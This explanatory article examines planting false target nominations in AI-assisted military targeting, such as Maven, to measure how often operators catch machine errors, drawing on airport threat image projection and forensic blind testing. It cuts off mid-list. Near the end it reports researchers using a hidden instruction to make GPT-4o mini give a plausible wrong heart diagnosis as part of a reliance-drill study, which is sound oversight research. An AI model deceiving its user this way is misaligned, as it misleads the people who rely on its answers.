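# Planting false target nominations to measure how often operators catch machine errors

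## What is a planted target nomination, and what would it reveal?

A planted target nomination is a false target that someone deliberately inserts into the queue of a military targeting system to see whether the person on duty rejects it. The idea applies to systems in which software searches sensor data for things to attack and a human *operator* must confirm or reject each find. A *nomination* is the software's proposal that a particular object, place or person is a valid target. A false nomination that the software produces by itself is a *natural error*. The makers of a planted nomination know the right answer in advance because they built it to be false. Airports already use a similar method, called threat image projection, in which software projects fictional weapons into X-ray images of baggage.

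Armed forces that use such software tend to answer worries about machine mistakes by saying that an operator can catch them. The strength of that answer depends on how often operators stop wrong nominations, which ordinary record-keeping does not measure.

### From sensor to strike

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, is a fair example of the sequence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reconstructs it from official demonstrations and from documents by Palantir, the company that integrates the software. The platform takes in data from drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, search the pictures, and a yellow box appears on the user's screen around anything that resembles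 a target. A person reviews the label. A user can then select the detected target on the same screen, compare the weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch its effects through the sensors.

In practice, more people are involved between the yellow box and the strike. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army information operations officer writing in a personal capacity, says in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it, and a commander makes the final decision.

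Suppose the yellow box surrounds a lorry that the software has labelled a missile launcher. If the operator rejects the nomination, the error ends there. If the operator approves it, the nomination goes to the lawyers and the commander, who may still stop it but now have less reason to doubt it because a person has endorsed it.

Two numbers describe how well the operator does this job:

- The **catch rate** is the share of false nominations that operators reject.
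- The **over-rejection rate** is the share of correct nominations that operators wrongly reject.

Neither number is much use alone. An operator who rejects every nomination catches all the false ones but also prevents the weapon from being used. Both numbers also depend on which part of the review chain is tested. An analyst may miss half of the false nominations while the lawyers and commanders who review them later stop most of those the analyst missed, so a tester has to say which part of the chain the figure describes.

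### What a difference in the catch rate does

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are false, and assume for simplicity that the operator approves all 900 correct ones. With a catch rate of 80%, the operator rejects 80 false nominations and approves 20, so 20 of the 920 approved targets, or 2.2%, are wrong. With a catch rate of 40%, the operator approves 60 false nominations, so 60 of 960 approved targets, or 6.3%, are wrong. The number of wrong targets triples because the operator catches fewer errors, even though the machine is the same.

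Dropping the simplifying assumption affects the number of valid targets lost more than the share of approvals that are wrong. If the operator who catches 80% of errors also rejects 5% of the correct nominations, the force loses 45 valid targets, and 20 of the 875 approvals are wrong, or 2.3%.

### Why the operating log cannot supply it

A targeting system can easily record how often operators reject its nominations, but those records don't show how many of the approved nominations were wrong. A 2% rejection rate could come from an excellent machine that rarely makes errors, or from a mediocre one whose operator has stopped checking the nominations, a failing that laboratory studies of people working with AI have documented.

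The arithmetic is short. Call the share of nominations that are false *p*, the catch rate *c* and the over-rejection rate *r*. The share of all nominations that operators reject is then

*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

The log supplies the total and none of the three quantities that go into it. Here are three quite different situations, each with 1,000 nominations and exactly 20 rejections (the figures are invented):

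| Situation | False nominations | Catch rate | Over-rejection rate | Wrong targets among 980 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent machine, perfect operator | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Mediocre machine, weak operator | 100 | 20% | 0% | 80 (8.2%) |
| Mediocre machine, operator rejecting at random | 100 | 2% | 2% | 98 (10%) |

The operator in the last row contributes nothing, because one target in ten is wrong both before and after the review. That operator's log would show the same rejection rate as the perfect operator's.

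Planted nominations are known to be false, so the share that operators reject gives a direct measure of the catch rate, *c*. That rate can then be used to estimate from the ordinary log how many nominations were false. If over-rejection is negligible, a 2% rejection rate with a 100% catch rate implies that about 2% of nominations were false. With a 20% catch rate, it implies that about 10% were false and that operators approved four out of five of them. These estimates rest on the large assumption that operators catch planted errors about as often as natural ones. If the planted items looked odd, or were far subtler than the machine's own errors, the measured catch rate would not apply to natural errors, however precise it was.

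More detailed logging gives only limited evidence of whether operators catch errors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that requires operators to check a set of data sources for schools, hospitals or housing near a proposed target. A log could show that the operator opened each source, but not whether they would have noticed a school near the target.

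Tests of the machine don't fill the gap either, because they concern *p*. Tech Brew reports that in US military testing, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against about 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and they describe how well each recognises objects, not how well a person checks a machine's finished proposal. The machine's own confidence is an even poorer guide. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* recounts an earlier trial of an experimental recogniser that did well in ideal conditions but much worse after a subtle change to them. Its true success rate was nearer 25%.

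### Why looking at the wreckage is not enough

The obvious alternative is to check what was hit after real strikes, but that may not reveal whether the target was the right one. Analysts do assess the damage, and Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes software that can review the resulting reports. These assessments are best at establishing that a building fell or a vehicle burned. From the air, it may be impossible to tell that the man in the vehicle was the wrong man.

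The doubt can last for years, as a 2019 strike shows. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, an attack hit a nearby vehicle, killing two men and maiming a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Maven detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part became public only in 2026, through a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified, so outsiders lack even the total they would need to calculate an error rate.

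Some errors do come to light. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a US missile struck an elementary school in Minab and killed civilians, including children. Fecteau thinks that outdated intelligence was the likely cause and that AI probably was not, so the case should not count as a proven machine error. It is still relevant to human review because, by his account, operators had validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence checks. A strike on a school full of children is also among the hardest mistakes to overlook. The sample of errors that surface is therefore skewed towards those with many victims, surviving witnesses or persistent journalists. Damage assessment also cannot measure over-rejection, because there is no damage to inspect when an operator turns a target down.

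### What is publicly known about review in practice

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video reported by DefenseScoop on 11 March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI tools could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, reported in The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, he said that humans "are always in the loop". Central Command has not named the tools, but Manson says in an interview in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that her own reporting identifies Maven as one of them.

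It is easier to establish how many targets were processed than how carefully people checked them. CSIS says the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. By early April 2026, Manson told Hendrix, Central Command was claiming over 12,000 for the whole campaign. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), published on 11 May, she says that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Spread evenly over a day, 5,000 is one every 17 seconds. Many people work in parallel, so each review can take longer than that, but the rate gives a sense of how many reviewers careful checking would need. The trend has been towards using fewer people. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a cell of roughly 20 people using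 Maven matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000 staff.

The best public evidence of what review is like for operators is an anecdote. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets surfaced, with little insight into why the machine had flagged them. This could be the second row of the table above or something close to the first. If nearly every proposal was sound, rapid acceptance was the correct behaviour, but neither the targeter nor Manson's readers can tell whether the proposals were sound. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no catch rate to support this. Fecteau insists that review is real but gives no catch rate either, and he worries that operators will increasingly validate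 the model's logic when they should challenge it. Training is short, at least for basic use. In early 2026 the U.S. Army was developing a standard eight-hour, hands-on operator course.

The most detailed claims about hurried review concern Israel, and the Israeli military disputes them. On 3 April 2024 the magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that reportedly scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants. Longreads (2024) reproduces a passage in which a source calls human personnel a "rubber stamp" and says he gave each target about 20 seconds, enough to check that the target was male. An officer quoted by UPI (2024) on 7 April also described 20 seconds per target and dozens of targets a day. According to Meyer's (2024) summary, *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*,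 Lavender's list held as many as 37,000 people at one point, and intelligence staff knew the system was 90% accurate. Meyer notes that the sources are anonymous and that Fortune, his magazine, could not verify them.

Taken at face value, 90% accuracy means one false nomination in ten, the same proportion as in the earlier worked example. That figure doesn't measure how often operators catch the errors, but the reported check allows a partial guess. Confirming that a target is male would catch a woman whom the system had wrongly flagged, but would do almost nothing to catch a wrongly flagged man. So even under the worst account, the catch rate depends on the kind of error.

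The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny the premise. Their April 2024 statement, archived by the AI Incident Database, says that they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and that analysts must examine each target independently. IDF (2024), published on 18 June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026, describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It says that a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides on the strike. The IDF give no review times or rejection rates. In mid-2024 *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, concluded that outsiders could not fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The two sides' claims are partly compatible, because officers could spend 20 seconds on an examination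 that the rules require to be independent.

The American debate has the same gap. Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) that "human in the loop" sets no threshold for how much the human must contribute. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional human rights commission on 16 September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," as reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Measuring how often operators catch errors would be one of the few ways to demonstrate that control.

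### Whether anyone does this already

As of early December 2026, no military is publicly known to plant false nominations in live targeting. This is only weak evidence that none does, because armed forces keep most details of their targeting secret. A military that ran such a programme would have an extra reason to hide it, since operators who read about it might start watching for the planted nominations.

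Public exercises come close to measuring how often operators catch machine errors. In a US Air Force experiment in July 2025, software proposed ways of matching weapons to targets in about eight seconds, while human crews took 16 minutes. Some of the software's proposals were not viable. It might, for example, pick an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that led the experiment, as saying that a human would have to check such output for the foreseeable future. The article gives no figure for how many of the bad proposals the humans caught, and it mentions no planted errors.

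## How does the airport version work, and does it measure real performance?

Airports have used threat image projection (TIP) to test working *screeners* with fictional weapons since about 2000, so there is a long record of what planted items can and cannot measure. Screeners are the security officers who inspect X-ray images of baggage and decide which bags to search. Real bombs and guns are so rare that an airport could wait years to find out whether a given screener would spot one. TIP presents fictional ones and records whether the screener reports each one. The share reported is the *hit rate*, the airport's equivalent of the catch rate.

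An airport screener catches a fictional weapon by raising an alarm about a bag that would otherwise pass, whereas an operator catches a false nomination by rejecting a target that the machine has already flagged. In both jobs, the mistake gets through when the person accepts the default outcome.

### At the X-ray machine

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe the routine for cabin baggage at one European airport:

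1. The airport loads a library of fictional threat images, which are X-rays of real kinds of weapon, onto its machines. This airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each. Bombs made up at least 600 of the images in each library, and every item appeared from four angles.
2. A screener logs in with a personal ID, so that each response belongs to a known person, and works at the screen for about 20 minutes before rotating to another position.
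3. As bags go through, the software picks some at random and merges a weapon into the X-ray image at a random position. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. Here it was 2.9%, or about one bag in 35.
4. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional.
5. If it was, the screener examines the same bag again without the projected weapon. If it was not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive.
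6. If the screener lets a projected weapon pass, the system records a miss and displays a message about it.

The second look protects passengers because a fictional gun may lie on top of a real knife, and a screener who has just been congratulated on finding the gun might otherwise let the bag through.

### A weapon in a real bag, or a whole prepared bag

For cabin baggage, the software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. For suitcases that travel in the hold, it may instead show a ready-made X-ray of a whole bag with a weapon already inside, which the European rules call a *combined threat image*. This only works where screeners cannot see the actual luggage, because otherwise they would notice that the suitcase on the screen never arrived.

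Complete images have two advantages. Their makers can inspect them beforehand and discard any that look wrong or are far too easy. They can also include harmless bags to measure the *false-alarm rate*, which is how often a screener raises an alarm for a harmless bag. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a hold-baggage library of complete images. Police experts chose 64 improvised bombs, and the designers combined each one with eight bags of varying difficulty. The library also held every bag without its bomb, so half of the images were harmless.

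Cabin TIP cannot produce a proper false-alarm rate. The software logs an alarm whenever a screener presses the button and no fictional weapon is present, but the bag may hold a real knife. Buser and colleagues add that many of these alarms are for bags that break a minor rule, such as the 100 ml limit on bottles. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin-baggage data, the rate of these alarms ranged from 0% for one screener to 19% for another, and nobody could tell from the log how much of the difference was due to excess caution.

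That is a serious gap, because screeners can get a high hit rate by raising too many alarms. A programme that planted only false nominations would have the same gap, since operators could get a high catch rate by rejecting too many nominations, and the programme could not measure that over-rejection.

### Origins and rules

In Route Fifty's June 2000 news report *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, Lyle Malotky, a scientific adviser at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said the idea dated from around 1990 but personal computers were too slow for it until the end of that decade. The FAA had leased 30 machines from three manufacturers for a trial the previous summer and had begun installing the system at large airports in May. It planned to have 1,200 machines at 454 airports by the end of 2002, at a cost of up to $80 million. The system's library held nearly 2,400 images of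 guns, knives, bombs and similar items. When a screener missed one, the conveyor belt stopped and a message appeared saying "You have not identified a fictional threat," and the screener then had to search the bag.

The FAA wanted to use TIP data for more than training. Gerald Dillingham of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told senators that the FAA had planned to use the data to help set performance standards, although delays had made that unlikely in the short run. By 2004 the method had spread to several countries. In *Increasing Efficiency in Airport Security Screening*, Schwaninger (2004) put the usual rate at one test image per 50 to 200 bags, rather lower than the rates airports use now.

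The European Union's main public rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015). Much of the 31 January 2020 version is about keeping the test secret until it is over. Nothing may alert the screener that a fictional image is coming or has just appeared until the system displays the result. Weapons must appear evenly across the image and never in one fixed spot. Where an airport uses complete prepared images, screeners must not be able to see the bags entering the machine, and the library must be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same image twice in 12 months.

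The regulation also requires the system to display a message when the screener reports a projected weapon, misses one, or raises an alarm when none was projected, and when a projection fails in a way the screener could see. Only authorised people may manage the system, and it must keep each screener's results for at least 12 months. National authorities must regularly check that the projections are realistic and the libraries are up to date. Airports must be able to adjust the share of bags that receive a projection, but the TIP provisions themselves do not specify that share. A separate Commission decision contains further technical requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended the rules on explosive-detection machines, dogs and airport supplies in February 2026 but did not change those on TIP.

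The United Kingdom also regulates TIP for cabin baggage, through its National Aviation Security Programme, and an outside contractor, the defence technology company QinetiQ, has a large part in running it. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the company creates the set of items used to make the fictional images. When another company turns those items into a library, QinetiQ checks the images for the aviation regulator and the transport ministry. It also processes results from UK airports and gives both bodies a monthly summary. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016, updated March 2025) lists the libraries that UK screening equipment may carry, so airports do not create their own test images.

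### Can the scores tell good screeners from weak ones?

A screener who scores 85% in spring and 95% in autumn may have improved or may have been shown easier pictures. Psychologists measure how much this kind of luck affects scores using *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation comes from those differences and 30% from chance. Researchers estimate it by dividing each person's results into two halves and checking how closely the halves agree. Buser and colleagues cite 0.7 as the minimum for comparing groups or for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a poor score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

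Early evidence on cabin baggage was discouraging because screeners' hit rates were inconsistent. Hofer and Schwaninger compared the hit rates of 333 cabin screeners on odd and even days and found a correlation of only 0.33, even with seven months of data. Correlations between successive blocks of months were higher, but none exceeded 0.58. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, whose system used complete prepared images, the odd–even correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 over 16 months.

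It is hard to say how much of this contrast was due to the prepared images. The cabin screeners had spent several weeks with the same library before the study and found nearly everything, so their performance varied little. The hold library was harder. Each bomb in it also stayed in the same position in the same bag, whereas a weapon projected into a passenger's luggage may appear in the open one time and behind a laptop the next. Schwaninger had complained in 2004 that random selection showed some screeners the same item many times and never showed it to others. He proposed a testing mode in which everyone would see the same items equally often.

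Buser and colleagues had much more data: 1,199,838 projections, shown to 728 cabin screeners at one airport between July 2015 and June 2019. They split each screener's results into two comparable halves at random, correlated the halves, and repeated this 10,000 times. Reliability rose with the number of projections in line with the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard rule for how a test improves as it gets longer. That allowed them to calculate how many projections per screener a given reliability requires:

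| Period | For 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2015 | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| July–December 2017 | 112 | 191 | 429 |
| January–June 2019 | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Average of all eight half-years | 125 | 214 | 481 |

Their rule of thumb is that a reliability of 0.7 requires about 100 projections, provided that screeners find fewer than 90% of them on average. The airport met that condition in the first five half-years. The number of projections required then rose, and by the first half of 2019 a reliability of 0.9 would have required more than any screener saw. By then, many screeners spent part of their time elsewhere or on equipment outside the study, and 82% of them saw too few projections even for a reliability of 0.8.

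Reliability fell because scores rose. When almost all screeners find almost everything, their scores bunch near the top and no longer separate the best screeners from the good ones. The rise may have meant better detection, or it may have meant that screeners had come to recognise the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year but may have left the great majority in place. Buser and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and no one could from the TIP results alone.

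Falling reliability does not make the average less precise. If every screener truly found 95% of projected weapons, TIP could not rank them, but the airport could still measure its overall hit rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. Reliability fell over the study's four years because the differences between screeners shrank faster than the random error in individual scores. An armed force that only wanted to know how many errors its operators catch as a group would have less reason to worry about reliability than an airport deciding whom to retrain.

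### Does a good score carry over to real weapons?

Consistent scores are of little use if they reflect only skill at spotting fictional weapons. Airports can check this with *covert tests*, in which a person tries to carry a real prohibited item past screeners who have had no warning. At the airport in the 2025 study, the quality-control team set the rules for choosing and hiding the item, auditors took it through security, and the team recorded whether anyone found it. Buser and colleagues kept only the tests in which the item was inside cabin baggage, which left almost 1,200 tests on about 470 screeners (their exact counts vary slightly within the paper). For each test, they calculated the screener's TIP hit rate over the six months on either side.

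Screeners with better TIP scores did better in the covert tests. Those with a TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher had 1.46 times the odds of finding the real item, after adjustment for the type of item, the checkpoint, the machine and the difficulty of the test. (This figure is from the paper's results table; its text gives 1.48.) Screeners found the item in 79% of tests overall, so someone one standard deviation above the average would find roughly 85%, and someone one standard deviation below it roughly 72%.

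The link is real but modest, and test difficulty mattered far more. The quality-control team graded its covert tests for complexity, and the odds of success were 88% lower in the most complex grade than in the least complex. A screener with an 80% chance of finding an item in the easiest tests would have about a 32% chance in the hardest. A figure such as "our screeners detect 79% of weapons" therefore depends partly on which tests were chosen, as would any catch rate from planted nominations.

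Projected weapons were also easier to find than smuggled ones, since the TIP hit rate was higher than 79%. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP score of 90% to detect 90% of actual threats. TIP is therefore better for ranking screeners than for estimating how often they miss real threats.

An airport can decide whom to retrain from a ranking of its screeners. Planted nominations would need to give an accurate catch rate, because measuring that rate is their main purpose. Suppose operators reject 90% of planted nominations, and the machine makes 100 false nominations of its own. Their commander would expect about 10 of those to get through. If the operators caught only 79% of the machine's errors, 21 would get through. There is no evidence on whether a gap this large, in either direction, would appear in targeting.

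TIP scores "predicted" covert-test results only in the statistical sense, because the scores included projections from the six months after each test. By then staff had discussed the result with the screener, so part of the association could reflect what people did after passing or failing. Covert tests are also staged. A terrorist would not follow the airport's protocol, and nobody knows what share of real attempts the screeners would have stopped. The 79% from the covert tests is probably closer to the truth than the TIP score, because the weapons were physical objects in physical bags.

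Covert tests cover work that TIP cannot, such as hand searches and pat-downs. Buser and colleagues argue that airports need both, partly because screeners who see weapons only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that no projection was present.

Earlier evidence was weaker. According to Buser and colleagues, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe compared TIP scores with covert test results in 2017 while evaluating a mobile game as a way to assess screeners. They found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data, which means that one score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other, and no correlation in another set. They concluded that the validity of TIP remained unclear. The covert tests may explain some of this weakness. Each yields only a pass or a fail, and screeners in the 2025 study took an average of 2.5 over four years, so the results are a very noisy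 measure of a screener's ability. Pooling more than a thousand tests can reveal a correlation that a small sample misses. Even so, the evidence that TIP is valid comes mainly from one airport.

### How convincing are the fictional weapons?

Screeners may find fictional weapons so easily partly because some of them look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 working screeners to rate 600 images that the TIP system at their own airport had produced. At least 12 screeners rated each image. They judged that 34% of the images had at least one of two kinds of fault.

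One fault was an *artefact*, a visible flaw that reveals the projection. Raters saw artefacts in 24% of the images. The software might push a weapon through the heel of a shoe, or leave a bomb floating at an angle above a laptop that is lying flat. The other fault was an unrealistic scenario, which raters saw in 26% of the images. The picture may be technically sound, but it shows a threat packed in a way no terrorist would pack it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Some images had both faults.

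The share of faulty images depended heavily on the background. When the software projected a weapon onto loose items in a tray, such as shoes, jackets and wallets, 65% of the images had a fault, compared with 8% when it used a bag or suitcase. X-rays of crowded bags show objects on top of one another, so a weapon can appear almost anywhere and still look plausible. Riz à Porta and colleagues therefore recommend using bags more often, but keeping some projections on trays, because screeners who never saw a weapon there might stop checking trays properly.

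The images were rendered well. No image received an average rating that indicated the wrong colour, size, resolution or edges. In a preliminary round of interviews, nine other screeners all said that no noise or delay from the machine gave the projections away. However, the system put the weapons in implausible places. Anyone who plans to build false targets may want to consider whether each one makes sense in its surroundings, as well as whether it looks real.

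Faults on this scale could account for much of the gap between TIP and covert tests. If screeners found every faulty image and 79% of the rest, their overall hit rate would be 86%, close to the 88% recorded at the airport in the 2022 study. This is only an illustration, because the 79% comes from the covert tests in the 2025 study. It also assumes that faults make weapons easy to find. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect that faults generally have this effect, but ratings of realism cannot establish that.

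The 34% could be too high or too low. The raters had an hour's instruction on what artefacts look like, plenty of time, and a button that drew a red frame around the weapon. A screener with a queue of passengers has none of these. When the researchers asked for a general impression, before the questions about specific faults, the raters judged only 14% of the images to look artificial. Screeners also rarely see real bombs and may not know when a projected one looks wrong. However, they may react to flaws that they do not consciously notice, which no questionnaire would pick up.

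Even worse, screeners might learn to look for artefacts instead of weapons, which Riz à Porta and colleagues raise as a security risk in its own right. This would be hard to spot from the scores, because the hit rate would go up while the chance of finding a real bomb went down.

Complete prepared images should do better, since their makers can remove unrealistic ones in advance. Buser and colleagues expect them to be more reliable and more valid but leave the question to future research. Schwaninger reported in 2004 that scores on a separate test of recognising guns and knives in X-rays had a correlation of more than 0.5 with performance on prepared TIP images. This result is encouraging but indirect, because it compares performance on two sets of pictures and involves no real weapons.

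Most of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Adrian Schwaninger, a psychologist, is an author of the 2005, 2022 and 2025 studies, and his 2004 paper promoted a new TIP system he and his colleagues had created with the equipment manufacturer Smiths Heimann. Buser and colleagues declare no competing interests, and several of the group's findings are unflattering to TIP, so there is no particular reason to distrust them. But covert-test results collected by an independent team at a few other airports could add more to the case for TIP than another million projections from the same source.

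## How would a false nomination be built and inserted into a targeting system?

A false nomination can be nothing more than a wrong label on a real object, because the operator's task is to find a reason to doubt a target the software has already marked. Airport software has to add a weapon to the image of a harmless bag, since screeners are tested on finding threats that nobody has pointed out. The operator's reason for doubt often lies outside the picture, perhaps in the date of the imagery or in a second photograph taken an hour later.

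The consequences of a mistake also differ. A screener who misses a projected gun lets an ordinary bag onto the aeroplane, but an operator who misses a planted nomination approves a strike on real coordinates, which someone or something then has to stop.

Planted nominations also test only one kind of mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Approving a false nomination is an error of commission. If the software correctly nominates a launcher but fails to flag the school next to it, the operator has no false nomination to reject, and a high catch rate does not show that the operator would notice the school.

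### Where the false targets would come from

Designers could draw on four main sources:

| Source | Certainty that it is false | Realism | Risk if an operator approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A past machine error, shown again | Depends on the later investigation | High, if the scene still looks current | A real place, possibly with people in it |
| A real civilian object with a false label | High when checked, but can expire | Perfect picture, perhaps an unlikely mistake | Highest, with civilians at the aim point |
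| Synthetic imagery | Very high | Lowest | Lower, if the ground is empty |
| A correct image with altered supporting data | Depends on what is known about the object | High | A real place, and the false data may spread |

Past errors are attractive because the machine really made them, but it is hard to establish that a past nomination was false. The US military and the survivor of the 2019 vehicle strike in Syria still disagree about who was inside, so designers could not use that case. An archive also contains only the errors that someone noticed. If operators caught most of those, a library built from the archive will consist mostly of errors that operators can catch, and the measured catch rate will be too high. A separate team could avoid this by re-examining a random sample of old nominations, including approved ones, with later imagery and plenty of time. This would be slow, but it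 would find some of the errors that operators missed.

An old image must also look current, so a picture of bare winter orchards would not work in June. A nomination that was false when the image was taken can also become true, since a barn that held only hay in March may hold a launcher by summer.

Relabelling a real civilian object is easier than adding a fake target to the image. For example, the designers could take a known dairy lorry and change its label to "missile launcher". The picture would have none of the artefacts that spoil some of the fake threat images used in airport screening, and footage from a second drone would show the same lorry. However, the software might never mistake a dairy lorry for a launcher, so the designers would need to know which objects it does mistake for one. The lorry's driver could also be killed if an operator approved the nomination and the strike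 was not stopped. Using an empty vehicle that the force owns, parked on a military range, would remove that danger, but operators may know what is on the range.

Synthetic imagery gives the most certainty that a nomination is false, because an object that designers draw into a picture of empty ground does not exist. But if they draw a convincing launcher, an operator who approves it has judged the picture correctly and is marked wrong. They should draw something harmless that the software might mistake for a launcher. Even then, an operator might reject it because the shadows fall the wrong way, which is no evidence that they would reject a genuine machine error.

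The fourth method changes the information that comes with the image but leaves the image alone. The Minab school strike shows how damaging such errors can be. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the United States had listed the site as a naval facility. An analyst noted in 2019 that the site had changed, but did so in a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating that database. In the mid-2010s, some US targeting data on places such as Syria was already 10 or 20 years old.

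The Pentagon's systems flagged some Iranian target records as outdated, and senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, according to a CNN report relayed in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that some Central Command staff expected Maven to identify old or conflicting intelligence. The article reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned, but software that draws on outdated records can turn them into false nominations.

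A planted version might pair a correct photograph of a school with a record describing it as a barracks. The operator would also have access to contradictory evidence, such as a recent image of a playground. Where the designers put that evidence determines what they measure. If they instead put it in a tool that the operator cannot open, as apparently happened with the 2019 remark for those preparing the strike, even a perfect operator will approve the target, and the test will reveal a fault in the databases. Some natural errors will be impossible to catch for the same reason, so a programme that plants only catchable ones will make human review look better than it is.

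Replayed errors from a random sample seem to be the best basis for a library of false nominations, with altered data added to cover mistakes like the one at Minab. There seems to be little reason to put false labels on occupied civilian vehicles in a live queue when an old scene or an empty lorry would work.

### Why the deception is hard to keep up

An airport screener judges one cabin bag at a time and learns the answer immediately. A targeting operator who doubts a nomination can ask for another sensor pass, check other intelligence or call a colleague. Good operators do these things, so they are the most likely to invalidate the test by discovering that the nomination was planted.

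A second sensor pass over a synthetic launcher will show empty ground, and it will divert a drone from watching something else. The result of checking other intelligence is harder to predict. Manson told GZERO Media that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven. A real launcher might leave traces in several of them, such as radio signals or earlier photographs, while a planted one leaves traces only where its designers put them. Some missing traces can be realistic, because a harmless lorry that the software has mislabelled would not have a launcher's radio signals either. But the lorry would have a history of its own, so an object with no history would look suspicious.

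An operator who calls a colleague about the false launcher can spread the error. The colleague may mark the launcher on another unit's map, and that unit may reroute a convoy to avoid it. If the operator later sees the mark, it will look like independent confirmation.

The simplest remedy is to end the test when the operator first tries to involve someone else, such as by requesting a drone or forwarding the item. The system then blocks the request and reveals that the nomination was planted. Software can block a request made on screen, but not a phone call or a shout across the room. Ending the test early also prevents anyone from learning what the operator would have decided after seeing the second picture.

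The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, puts mock cases with known answers into its real casework. It first studied how each section received and processed evidence, so that the mock cases would look real. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory's quality division submitted 973 of these blind samples between 2015 and 2018. The laboratory completed 901 of them, and analysts recognized only 51 as tests, although that count may leave out samples that analysts suspected but didn't report.

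Houston uses case managers, who stand between the analysts and whoever requested the test. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article about the programme, calls such a system necessary for blind testing. An analyst who has no direct contact with the police cannot find out that a case is fictional by phoning a detective. A targeting force could similarly route requests for more imagery or intelligence through a small desk whose staff know which nominations are planted and can supply a prepared reply.

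The same article cites advice from US presidential science advisers that neither the examiner nor anyone the examiner deals with should know the right answer. A targeting force can't follow this fully, because someone who knows the nomination is false has to be able to stop the strike. It could keep that person away from the operator and have the desk reply in writing, so that nobody gives the answer away by tone of voice.

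### Reliance drills

The closest published proposal is the *reliance drill*, an exercise that tests whether people notice mistakes planted in an AI system's advice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. To show how easily a tester can produce mistakes, they gave the language model GPT-4o mini a hidden instruction to mislead its user. When asked which heart condition causes a particular heart sound, the model gave a wrong diagnosis with a plausible explanation, although it usually answers this question correctly.

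They propose five steps:

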